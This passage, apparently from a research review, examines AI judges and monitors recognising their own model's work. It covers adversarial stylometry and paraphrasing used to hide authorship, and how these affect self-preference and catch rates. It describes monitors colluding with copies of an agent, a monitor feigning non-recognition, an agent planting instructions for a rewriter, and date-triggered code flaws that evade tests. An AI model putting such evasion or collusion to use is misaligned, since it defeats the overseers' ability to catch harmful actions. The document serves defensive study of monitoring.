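The average error rate was 8% for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges and 34% for the open-weight ones. The table applies the formula to a judge with an 8% error rate and three possible partners.

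| Second judge | Error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, if errors were independent | 8% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Leading model from another provider | 8% | 0.42 | 3.7% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% |

Shared errors make the second leading model about a sixth as useful as it would be if its errors were independent. The open-weight model does no better, because it makes so many mistakes of its own, and it would also reject many more good answers. These judges compared responses, so the figures may differ for monitors that read an agent's actions.

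A different kind of checker doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate even with those of another type of model that scores texts against a rubric. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.8 largely with models from the same family, whose agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using evaluators from another laboratory would weaken this objection, but the results of Hossain and colleagues suggest it would not remove it.

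Because errors are correlated across models, a developer who switches to a monitor from another family should expect protection mainly against collusion, and little against honest mistakes. This is no reason to prefer a copy of the agent, which is likely to share at least as many blind spots. Whether switching is worthwhile depends again on $d$. If a monitor from another family never treats the agent's work as its own, its catch rate is its own $c$. In the first worked example, the copy catches 62% of harmful actions, so a considerably less capable outside monitor would still be an improvement. If $d$ is only 0.02, the copy catches 88%, and the outside monitor has to be nearly as good as the copy is when it doesn't recognise the author.

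A monitor from another model family may also be lenient toward the agent, if models protect AI agents for the same reason they protect human colleagues.

A provider may also block requests that a monitor needs to process. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared several models as monitors of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers could use only through the providers' online services, did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the services blocked some requests. A developer who relies on another company's model would need an arrangement that lets the monitor read harmful material, or an open-weight model run on the developer's own computers.

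## Adversarial stylometry: disguising who wrote a text

Adversarial stylometry means altering a text so that analysis of its style fails to identify the author or points to someone else. Researchers first studied it to protect people such as whistle-blowers, whose employers might compare an anonymous letter with their other writing. A developer who wants to stop a model from recognising its own work has a similar problem, but most evidence on disguise comes from human writers.

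### Obfuscation, imitation and translation

In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt tested three strategies. In obfuscation, writers change their style in any way they like to avoid being recognised. In imitation, they copy the style of a particular person, who may then get the blame for the text. In machine translation, they use software to translate a finished text into another language and back, hoping to remove their habits of style.

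Researchers recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. They described their neighbourhood in a disguised style, then their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, based on a 2,500-word extract from *The Road*. The task took about an hour on average.

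Three classifiers trained on the existing writing were then tested on identifying the writers. Two did no better than chance on the obfuscated passages. The third used 557 features, mostly function words, and did somewhat better. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that with 40 candidates, precision fell from over 80% to less than 10% on obfuscated passages and less than 5% on imitations. Guessing would give 2.5%. When McCarthy was one of the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The writers had mostly used simple tricks, such as shorter sentences and plainer words.

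*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) found the same large drop in the original data, but concludes that this drop overstates the effect of disguise. The disguised passages differed from the training texts in topic as well as style, and there were no passages on the same topics in the writers' normal style for comparison. In the replication, new writers all described their neighbourhood. They were randomly assigned to three groups, with 21 given no instructions about style, 27 told to obfuscate and 17 told to imitate McCarthy. With ten candidates, accuracy was about 40% without a disguise and about 20% with either kind of disguise. Since guessing gives 10%, disguise removed about two thirds of the accuracy above chance. Imitation worked best in the original study and obfuscation in the replication, but the groups were too small to settle which strategy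 is better.

Brennan and colleagues found machine translation disappointing. One classifier, which looks at how writers choose between synonyms, was right 84.5% of the time on the original texts and 75% after Google had translated them through German and Japanese and back into English. Translation also often distorted the meaning. After a round trip through German, McCarthy's "the things you put into your head" became "the things that you are dead set on". Google's translations had improved by the time of the replication, and a round trip through Japanese lowered accuracy about as much as imitation did while usually keeping the meaning. But the software left some short sentences unchanged and copied misspellings such as "optomistic", which could identify a writer who often makes that mistake.

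### Changing the words that give a writer away

Disguising a text by hand is slow, as *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) notes, so researchers have tried to automate it. A program has to find the features that identify the author, change them, and check that the text still means the same thing.

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, worked out the first two steps on the Federalist Papers. They imagined that James Madison wanted the 12 disputed essays to look like Alexander Hamilton's. Their program found the word whose frequency best separated the two men's known essays, and the frequency that divided them. It then set that word aside and repeated the search, producing a ranked list of words with a target frequency for each.

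The first list included many rare words, and half of the essays were still attributed to Madison after the words at the top of the list were adjusted. The program did better when it considered only words that Hamilton or Madison used more than once per 1,000 words. In essay 49, for example, it called for six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on" and 27 changes to other words. After such changes, five classifiers based on earlier studies of the papers each attributed all 12 essays to Hamilton.

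Kacmarcik and Gamon report an average of 14.2 changes per 1,000 words, but the true number may be about twice that. They count 42 changes in the 3,849 words of essay 49, or 10.9 per 1,000. But six uses of "upon" exceed their target of 3.1 per 1,000 words only if the essay has fewer than about 1,930 words. At that length, 42 changes are at least 22 per 1,000.

They also changed only the word counts given to the classifiers and never rewrote the essays. An editor would have to find places for six more uses of "upon", and each new sentence would change other counts too. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the essays would keep their meaning.

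Unmasking, which repeatedly removes the most useful words and retrains the classifier, still showed the pattern typical of a single author when it compared the altered essays with Madison's. Adjusting all 35 words on the list instead of 14 weakened this pattern, but raised the reported number of changes to 25.1 per 1,000 words. Changing a few common words can defeat a classifier that depends on them, but defeating a method that uses the rest of the vocabulary takes much more editing.

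### Safe, sound and sensible

From 2016 to 2018, the PAN competitions, which also tested authorship verification, included a task on disguising who wrote a text. PAN calls a disguise program safe if forensic analysis of its output doesn't reveal who wrote the original, sound if the output follows from the meaning of the original, and sensible if the output doesn't look suspicious. Authorship verification software measured safety, and people judged the other two.

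A program can meet some of these criteria by ignoring the rest. One that returns the text unchanged is sound and sensible but not safe, and one that replaces every text with the same unrelated passage is safe but not sound. The seven participating teams had less extreme versions of this problem. Some made cautious edits that left most verifiers still able to identify the author, while others prevented several verifiers from doing so but produced text that was hard to read.

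Sensibleness matters for secrecy as well as readability. If a disguised text reads oddly, an analyst may notice the disguise and try to undo it.

### Searching for a disguise

A program can test changes on a classifier instead of choosing features in advance. Mutant-X does this with a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes many altered copies of a text, keeps the most promising and alters those again. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) explains that Mutant-X needs only the classifier's output, as does ParChoice, which tries combinations of paraphrases. Another method, A⁴NT, needs access to the classifier's internal workings.

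The search may find changes that fool only the classifier it used. If that classifier relies heavily on commas, for example, the search will soon remove them, but this will hardly affect an analyst's classifier that uses function words. *Avengers Ensemble!* tries to reduce this problem by searching against a group of classifiers instead of one.

### StyleRemix

Language models can rewrite text fluently, but a general request to "rewrite" a text may leave its author's most distinctive habits intact. In *StyleRemix*, Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues (2024) target those habits directly. They chose seven aspects of style: length, function words, reading level, formality, sarcasm, active or passive voice, and type of writing. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 1,500 paragraphs in 16 ways, such as more formally or less formally. They then used each set of rewrites to train a small LoRA update to Llama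 3 8B that shifts text toward that style.

To disguise an author, StyleRemix compares the author's average on each aspect with the average of all candidates. It picks the aspects where the author differs most and applies the updates that push the text back towards the average. The further the author is from the average, the stronger the update, with weights from 0.7 to 1.5.

Fisher and colleagues tested it on 14 authors of speeches, novels, scholarly texts and blogs. They trained one classifier for each kind of text, with an average accuracy of 94% on the originals, and measured

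$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on rewrites}}{\text{accuracy on originals}}$$

They measured how well each rewrite preserved meaning by comparing its embedding with the original's. The table compares round-trip translation through German and French, a plain instruction to Llama 3 70B to rewrite the text, and the version of StyleRemix that merges several updates. All figures are percentages.

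| Texts | Translation, drop | Translation, similarity | Llama 3 70B, drop | Llama 3 70B, similarity | StyleRemix, drop | StyleRemix, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 10.3 | 89.1 | 16.8 | 80.2 | 41.2 | 77.3 |
| Novels | 7.0 | 85.2 | 11.3 | 81.5 | 28.6 | 76.1 |
| Scholarly texts | 1.5 | 92.8 | 2.5 | 84.0 | 9.2 | 75.3 |
| Blogs | 9.4 | 83.7 | 18.9 | 77.8 | 41.0 | 73.7 |

StyleRemix hides authors much better than the other two, but its rewrites are less similar to the originals. Even its best results leave a lot of evidence of who wrote the text. If the classifier was 94% accurate on the original speeches, a drop rate of 41.2% still leaves it at 55%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three US presidents. An older method, JamDec, achieved the largest drop on blogs, 56.4%, but with a similarity of only 45.1%.

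The similarity score can also miss serious changes, because a single wrong word barely changes the embedding of a paragraph. One blog post described a teacher on crutches "hobbling around the classroom". The translation replaced the crutches with "the gardens". A method that moves word choice and sentence length towards an average changed "hobbling" to "sobbing" and the teacher's name from Curphey to Murphy. Yet this method had the highest average similarity on blogs, 85.8%.

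*Occluded Oculus* (2026) combines repeated translation, imitation by a language model, and line-by-line paraphrasing. The translation software and the language model run on the writer's own computer, which matters to a whistle-blower who can't safely paste a letter into an online service. Combining methods probably removes more of the original style, but it also creates more opportunities for errors.

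### An analyst who knows about the disguise

A weakness of most of these tests is that the analyst's classifier was trained only on undisguised text. A real analyst may know or guess which method the writer used, and can then run known texts by every candidate through the same method and train a new classifier on the results. The new classifier can work without undoing the disguise because it only has to find differences between the candidates' writing that remain after it.

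Suppose Anna and Ben both use "on" three times per 1,000 words, but Anna also uses "upon" three times and Ben never does. A program disguises their texts by changing every "upon" to "on". A classifier that looks for "upon" will now attribute every text to Ben. But Anna's texts now contain "on" six times per 1,000 words and Ben's only three, so a retrained classifier can still tell them apart. To remove this evidence, the program would have to give both writers the same rate of "on".

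*Avengers Ensemble!* reports that a retrained classifier resists ParChoice disguises tuned to the original classifier. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) focuses on this kind of attack.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on rewritten answers from language models, and its results suggest how much accuracy an analyst can keep by retraining on disguised text. It lost less than 6 points on paraphrases but 39 on one-paragraph summaries. Retraining can recover evidence the disguise has moved or changed, but not evidence it has deleted.

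The attack requires some knowledge of the disguise. This may not be hard to get, since the replication study cites findings that analysts can often guess which languages a translated text has passed through and how many times. A writer could make retraining harder by choosing a disguise at random for each text. The analyst would then have to train on all the likely disguises and find features that survive every one.

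### Can a judge learn to see through the disguise?

A language model that judges rewritten texts is usually in a weaker position than this analyst. It may read thousands of paraphrases, but nobody tells it which were its own, and it normally keeps no memory between conversations. To learn from disguised texts, the judge needs labels or other feedback that depends on who wrote each one.

A developer could supply such feedback by accident. If the judge's prompt contains past verdicts along with the names of the models, these serve as labelled examples. In Dietrich's experiment, 40 such examples made Claude almost perfect at naming the writer, although those texts were not paraphrased. A developer could also supply the feedback through further training, by rewarding a judge for agreeing with human ratings of paraphrased answers. If people usually prefer the answers that the judge's own model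 wrote, the judge could learn to reward whatever traces of its style survive the paraphrase, without being asked about authorship.

A capable model could also produce its own training examples. If it knows which paraphraser the developer uses, it could answer the same question, imagine or generate a paraphrase of that answer, and compare the result with the text it was given. This would take deliberate effort and is more plausible for a monitor with hidden aims than for an ordinary judge. A developer can make this harder by keeping the rewriting instructions out of the monitor's prompt and training data.

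### Paraphrasing against AI-text detectors

The same contest between disguise and retraining has occurred with detectors of AI-written text. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrased text could evade the detectors of the time. Some newer detectors are much harder to evade.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open one, RoBERTa. They took 1,992 human texts, from restaurant reviews to excerpts from novels, and had four language models write a matching text for each. They then ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humaniser" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of AI texts that each detector missed, across the 24 combinations of model and type of text.

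| Detector | Missed before StealthGPT | Missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 to 2.0 | 0 to 5.0 |
| OriginalityAI | 0 to 4.5 | 2.3 to 20.7 |
| GPTZero | 0 to 7.0 | 25.5 to 77.3 |
| RoBERTa | 0.5 to 51.0 | 15.1 to 95.0 |

Rewriting hardly affected Pangram's results, while GPTZero missed more than half of the texts in most of the combinations. This may be because the two detectors work differently. Epoch AI, a research group, describes GPTZero as relying on how predictable the words are and how much this varies, and Pangram as a classifier trained on examples. Rewriting can easily change how predictable a text is. The figures before rewriting somewhat overstate the performance of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold on the same texts they used to test it.

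StealthGPT also changed the content. In a passage about respectful language, it added a recommendation from "The Council of Mayo Clinic in 2017". In a news story, it invented a part-time state employee and a "recent court loss". If a developer ran an agent's output through such a tool before a monitor reviewed it, the monitor might flag things the agent never did.

Practised human readers also detect AI text well. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, people read 300 non-fiction articles and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. According to Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, those who often used language models for writing did very well without any training. Pangram, which has an interest in the result, also reports that its own detectors, including its "Humanizer" model, found all of the AI text, and about 90% of it after paraphrasing and humanising.

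Current detectors miss more AI text when the model imitates a particular author's style. In 2026, Epoch AI showed three models five passages by a particular author and asked them to write something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these texts, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%, compared with at most 1% when the models got only a short request on the same topic. For scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. The experiment did not test paraphrasing.

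### What carries over to a model and its copy

A detector can recognise paraphrased text as AI-written without identifying which model wrote it. If Gemini paraphrases an answer by Claude, the result is still AI text, and a good detector should classify it that way. But a Claude judge would have to identify the text as Claude's, and the paraphrase may have replaced many of Claude's habits with Gemini's. Pangram's success against StealthGPT is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise its own work after it had been paraphrased.

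The results of retraining carry over mainly as a warning about how to test a disguise. A developer who shows that an untrained judge can't recognise rewritten text should also train a classifier on rewritten text by the same models. If the classifier can tell which model wrote a text, the text still contains evidence that a future judge could use.

The developer has two advantages over a whistle-blower. The first is access to the judge. A whistle-blower rarely knows which classifier an employer will use, whereas the developer can test thousands of rewritten texts on the judge and keep the changes that most often fool it, much as Mutant-X does. This works only if the judge answers honestly. A judge with hidden aims could pretend not to recognise its own writing, and the search would then settle on an ineffective disguise.

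The developer can also put every answer through the same rewriting process, so that signs of disguise don't reveal which one is the judge's own. A whistle-blower can't ask every other suspect to write in a disguised style, so those signs may themselves be a clue. But Anna and Ben's case shows that the same process doesn't guarantee the same style. Fisher and colleagues observed that general language models sometimes pull texts towards a formal, "model"-like style. A judge's own model would therefore be a poor choice of rewriter, since it might add the habits the developer wants to remove.

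Partial protection is also worth more to a developer than to a whistle-blower, who may lose their job after one correct identification. If a developer's rewriting halves the share of actions that a monitor recognises as coming from copies of itself, it also halves the resulting drop in the catch rate, as long as the rewriting doesn't hide evidence of harm.

That condition is much stricter for actions than for letters and blog posts. Replacing "on" with "upon" rarely matters in an essay, but changing one word in a command can change what it does. Code also has few of the function words that these methods alter most easily. The results on human prose suggest that a developer can make a model's explanations harder to recognise with a moderate loss of meaning. They give little reason to expect the same for the commands and code that a monitor most needs to read exactly.

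## Paraphrasing and style normalisation for judges and monitors

A developer who wants to stop a judge from recognising its own answer can rewrite that answer, the rival's answer or both. Few experiments have measured how this affects verdicts, and their results are mixed. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often after another model swapped two words in them, but more often after the judges themselves paraphrased the rival's answer.

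### Two swapped words

Mahbub and Feng tested five judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. They used 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 4,200 words. Each model picked one of four options and gave a short reason. A judge then saw the passage, the question and two answers, its own and another model's, and said which was correct. It judged every pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng dropped pairs on which the judge changed its verdict and pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. The harmful cases are the remaining pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

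The stronger judges overrated themselves, while the weaker ones underrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges, gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models, but its win rate according to the answer key was 66%.

In a separate prompt, each judge had to pick which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, this choice and the verdict had a correlation of 0.63. If judges picked their own answer half the time on both questions, the two choices would agree in about 82% of cases. The correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge that would still choose the same wrong option will mark it correct, and may then pick that answer as its own because it matches what the judge would give.

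Mahbub and Feng changed the style without changing the option by having Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. They left the rival's answer unchanged. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers, especially the stronger judges, and better at choosing the right answer in the harmful cases. The table gives results in percent for four more judges, with verdicts for harmful cases only and recognition scores for all pairs.

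| Judge | Right verdicts, original | Right verdicts, two words swapped | Recognition, original | Recognition, two words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The gains are small. After the swap, three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The gains also don't correspond closely to recognition. Mistral improved the most, although it rarely identified its own answers even before the swap and its recognition score fell by only about one point.

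Predictability could explain part of the effect. A swap replaces a word that the judge's own model chose with one it was probably less likely to choose, which makes the answer less predictable to the judge. A judge that favours predictable text, as Wataoka and colleagues found most judges do, would then favour its own answer less even if it had never recognised it. Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea of small changes from detectors that rely on this drop in predictability, so their experiment can't separate the effect of predictability from that of self-recognition.

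The swaps might also simply have made the answers worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and those judges' verdicts changed much less. Mahbub and Feng also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap, with five people rating each, and found no difference in quality. The 2,500 ratings were enough to detect a split of roughly 52 to 48.

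However, the third-party control does not account for how sure each judge is of the answer. In a harmful case, the judge got the question wrong, while a third-party judge may have got it right. A judge that is unsure of the answer is easier to sway with any small change to the text, whoever wrote it.

### What the result shows under a stricter control

Much of the bias on this dataset disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers. Of the three judges they retested, only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers. They did not retest Llama 4 Maverick or DeepSeek-V3, two of the three judges in which Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference.

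Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the other two judges in the retest, had no bias towards their own text for the swap to remove. The swap made them less likely to choose their own answers, which helps when those answers are wrong but hurts when they are right. Across both kinds of case, Mahbub and Feng found that accuracy rose by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 4 Scout, but fell by 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. The most biased judges benefited least, which is the opposite of what a remedy for self-preference should do.

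The likely reason is that a strong judge's own answer is usually right. Suppose it is right in 66 of 100 pairs, and the swap makes the judge 6 percentage points less likely to choose it in any pair. The judge then loses about four right verdicts and gains about two. The same change raises the accuracy of a weak judge, whose own answer is wrong more often than right.

The two-word result still shows that verdicts depend partly on wording irrelevant to which answer is right, and that this wording affects a judge's verdicts on its own answers more than other judges' verdicts on the same answers. It doesn't show that self-recognition is the cause. A better test would use Roytburg and colleagues' control and swap two words in another model's wrong answer to a question that the judge also got wrong. If the judge's verdict changed just as much, uncertainty would be enough to explain the result.

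### When the judge paraphrases its rival

Mahbub and Feng found that when judges paraphrased the rival's answer, they became better at picking out their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. The paraphrasing was meant to make both answers read like the judge's own work, which should reduce a judge's bias towards its own answer if style causes it.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to what they call shared belief. When two answers look alike, the judge favours the one whose option it agrees with, which is usually the option it chose before. This could also explain the higher recognition scores, because a judge that can't tell two texts apart by style can still work out which option it would have picked.

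Shared belief explains why the bias survived the paraphrase, but not why it grew. Suppose style adds 10 points to a judge's preference for its own answer and belief adds 20. Removing the style should then reduce the preference from 30 points to 20. For it to grow instead, the judge must rely more on belief when it has no other cue, or the paraphrase must have made the rival's answer less convincing. The paraphrase could easily have done this, since the judge was restating an argument for an option it had rejected. The third-party control and the human ratings tested the swapped words, so they can't rule this out.

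In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng tested whether a judge's preference for its own style could outweigh its belief about which option was right. They paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's right option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the right option when they had written the reason for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice. The two weaker judges instead stuck to their wrong option more often when the rival had argued for it.

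Both results would also follow if judges preferred better arguments, since stronger models probably write better ones. When Mahbub and Feng later compared only reasons written by the three strongest models, the switch was smaller but did not disappear, so argument quality probably explains only part of it.

That later work calls the word swap "redaction" and treats harmful self-preference as collusion. The paraphrase result is a good reason to distinguish the two, since a judge that still believes its wrong answer would accept that answer from any author.

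### Restyled code

Mahbub and Feng also tried restyling program code. They started with wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B to programming tasks that Chen, Wei and colleagues had used. Qwen3-Coder rewrote these solutions in another idiom, leaving the comments unchanged. Mahbub and Feng ran both versions on each task's test cases and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. Each Llama model then compared its own wrong program with a right one by another model. The table gives average percentages over six rival models, weighted equally.

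| Judge | Right verdicts, original | Right verdicts, restyled | Recognition, original | Recognition, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 30 | 43 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 48 | 17 | 14 |

The share of correct verdicts rose or stayed the same against every rival, but some of the samples are tiny. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 66.67% to 83.33% against Llama 3.2 1B, which would match a change from four to five correct verdicts out of six.

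Recognition is again a doubtful explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct verdicts against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 23% to 55% while its recognition score stayed at about 14%. Restyling a faulty program may instead make the fault easier to see. If so, it would also help a judge that had written neither program, which would be simple to test.

### Rewriting both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers to each open-ended instruction in the same style. They measured bias as in their main experiment, but used only two of the three reference models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3 because it had done the rewriting. The Llama judges compared answers rewritten in an "attractive" style, and the Qwen judges compared answers rewritten in a humorous style.

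| Judge | Bias before, in points | Bias after, in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

Only the first of these reductions is clearly larger than chance would produce. The experiments used 500 instructions. If a judge and the reference models disagree on about a quarter of them, each bias score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the changes for the two largest models could easily be noise.

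Chen, Wang and colleagues compared embeddings before and after rewriting to check that the meaning was preserved, but this comparison can miss a changed fact. They suggest that the remaining bias may come from the content of the answers, in line with Mahbub and Feng's shared belief.

Differences between the two studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues used an outside rewriter to change both answers, while Mahbub and Feng had the judges themselves paraphrase only the rival's answer. The tasks also differed. An open-ended instruction often has no single right answer, so style can account for more of the difference between two answers. On a multiple-choice question, the judge can still see which option was chosen, however the reason is worded.

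### Structure and ideas survive rewording

Even thorough rewording leaves the order of points and the choice of what to say unchanged. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) measured how well these identify AI-written company blog posts. The human posts dated from before ChatGPT, and five models each wrote a matching post from a brief. Another model answered questions about every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section or restates it at the end. A classifier using 176 such structural features separated AI posts from human ones with an F1 score of 97.0%.

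Each model then reworded its own posts to remove typical signs of AI writing while keeping every claim. This broke up 73% of the 13-word sequences in an average post, but the classifier's F1 score fell only to 96.1%. A classifier using only style features scored 88.1% before the rewording and 87.1% after.

The structural features also identified which of six sources (five models and humans) had written a post 68.6% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Human posts were the easiest to identify, so accuracy for the five models alone is lower, at roughly 63%. Madler measured this only on the original posts, so nobody knows how accurate it would be after rewording. Each model reworded only its own posts, so the effect of rewriting by a different model is also untested.

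Structure may reveal that a text is AI-written more reliably than it reveals which AI wrote it. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) found that four models wrote introductions to research articles that were rigid in the same ways. A judge can't use a habit that every model shares to tell its own text from another model's.

A more drastic kind of rewriting reduces a text to an outline. For *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had models turn a million web documents into lists of short items, each describing a point and labelling its role, such as "evaluation". One of those models then paraphrased the outlines to remove any phrases carried over from the originals. The researchers trained a detector, also called IdeaLens, on these outlines to tell AI documents from human ones. On texts whose ideas and words came from the same source, it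 caught 91.1% of the AI documents and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the human ones.

IdeaLens responds to ideas more than to prose. It flagged 95% of documents when a model wrote from only a topic, but 7% when the model followed a full human outline. In another test, people wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 34 of these, and the Pangram detector flagged four. IdeaLens seems to rely mainly on the content of a text rather than its order, because shuffling the items in an outline made no difference and the roles were almost useless without their descriptions.

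An outline therefore hides an AI writer's wording but not the fact that the ideas came from an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues did not test whether it also hides which AI. After paraphrasing and stripping, Modarres and colleagues' classifier still identified the model more than half the time, which suggests that some of the choices an outline preserves may differ between models. A judge that receives outlines would still see every claim it agrees or disagrees with.

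### What each kind of rewriting removes and costs

| Method | What it mainly removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping the format | Headings, lists, bold type, punctuation habits | Wording, claims | Can damage code and make long texts hard to read |
| Swapping a few words | A few word choices | Almost everything else | Can turn a strong judge against its own right answers |
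| Paraphrase by a third model | Much of the wording | Claims, often layout | Can change the meaning, and adds the third model's style |
| Paraphrase of the rival by the judge | Differences in wording between the answers | Claims | Increased harmful self-preference in Mahbub and Feng's test |
| Structured summary | Nearly all wording and layout | Main ideas | Loses exact wording, code and small details |

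For a judge that compares prose, the most promising choice is to strip the formatting from both answers and have a third model paraphrase them. Modarres and colleagues found that stripping and paraphrasing remove mostly different clues to authorship, and treating both answers alike avoids marking one as altered. There is still little evidence that this makes verdicts fairer. It comes mainly from the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, which did not strip the formatting separately.

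Swapping words is cheap and hardly affects the meaning, but it leaves most of the style that identifies the model. A structured summary removes much more and need not be expensive. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $66,400 on their million documents, or less than seven cents each. Structured summaries suit a judge that compares arguments or plans. They are useless for judging the quality of the writing, and risky if correctness depends on a detail the summary might leave out.

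### Whose style the rewriter adds

A paraphrase replaces one model's style with another's. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that after ChatGPT paraphrased texts by various authors, a classifier's performance at naming the original author dropped by 57.1%. The drop was only 6.9% when the researchers counted ChatGPT as the author of the paraphrases. For some authors, repeated paraphrasing brought the texts even closer to the paraphraser's style.

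Paraphrasing can even make human writing look like a model's. Ardoin and colleagues tried to identify AI text from a model's internal activations, and their method became less accurate when they paraphrased the human texts as well as the AI ones. If people write the harmful actions used to test a monitor, a developer could run those actions and the agent's through the same paraphraser so that the tests no longer stand out as human.

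The choice of rewriter matters more for a monitor than for a judge that compares two answers. If a judge's own model rewrites both answers, both acquire a familiar style, so neither gains an advantage. But a monitor usually scores one action at a time, and if its own model rewrites every action, it may attribute all of them to its copies. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions by unfamiliar authors and 60% when it recognises the author, so it would catch only 60% of all harmful actions if it attributed every action to its copies. A rewriter whose style the monitor doesn't associate with itself could bring the rate back towards 90%.

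A rewriter from another laboratory may still write in a style that the monitor mistakes for its own. Some models from other laboratories write so much like Claude that Claude models identify their texts as Claude's. The developer should therefore show the monitor some of the rewriter's own texts and check how often the monitor identifies them as its own.

### When the monitor must see the exact text

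Rewriting can remove the evidence a monitor needs. Suppose an agent reports, "I turned off the failing security test so that the build would pass." A paraphraser might turn this into "I adjusted the test configuration to complete the build," which is not quite false but omits that a security test is off. Language models tend to blur meaning this way. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that they consistently alter what people meant to say, and that extensive use of them led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

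Rewriting is even riskier for code. The format stripping in Modarres and colleagues' experiment removed indentation, which doesn't matter in an essay but determines how a Python program runs. When they paraphrased a third of an answer's sentences, they left executable code unchanged. A monitor could similarly read the agent's explanations in paraphrase and its commands and code exactly as written. But code also carries a stylistic fingerprint, which this would leave intact, and the commands and code are often the part that does the damage.

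Restyling code and then testing it, as Mahbub and Feng did, is a partial solution. Ordinary tests check a program's outputs on ordinary inputs, but a planted flaw may be active only on a particular date or for a particular user. Restyling could therefore remove the flaw without causing any test to fail, and the monitor would approve a safe program while the dangerous original runs. The developer can avoid this by running the restyled version instead of the original, though restyling may introduce new bugs.

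The monitor can also score each action twice, in separate conversations, once in its original form and once paraphrased. The system then acts on the higher of the two risk scores. An action goes unflagged only if both scores are low, so a detail lost in the paraphrase can still raise the alarm in the original. This doubles the number of monitor calls and produces more false alarms. If the originals consistently get lower scores than the paraphrases, and only for actions by copies of the monitor, this may also indicate that the monitor is lenient towards work it recognises.

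All of this assumes that the rewriter is honest. A copy of the agent could collude with it by leaving out incriminating details, or by adding a signal for the monitor to let the action pass. An older model that the developer trusts is a safer choice, and rewriting a text takes less ability than spotting a subtle attack in it. But a weak model may misunderstand complicated work, and the agent could hide instructions to the rewriter in its output. For code, an ordinary formatting program would not follow such instructions or collude, because it only applies fixed rules for spacing and layout. However, it leaves the structure of the program and most of the names unchanged.

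### How to test a disguise

A developer should measure recognition, verdicts and the detection of real faults separately, because a disguise can improve one and worsen another.

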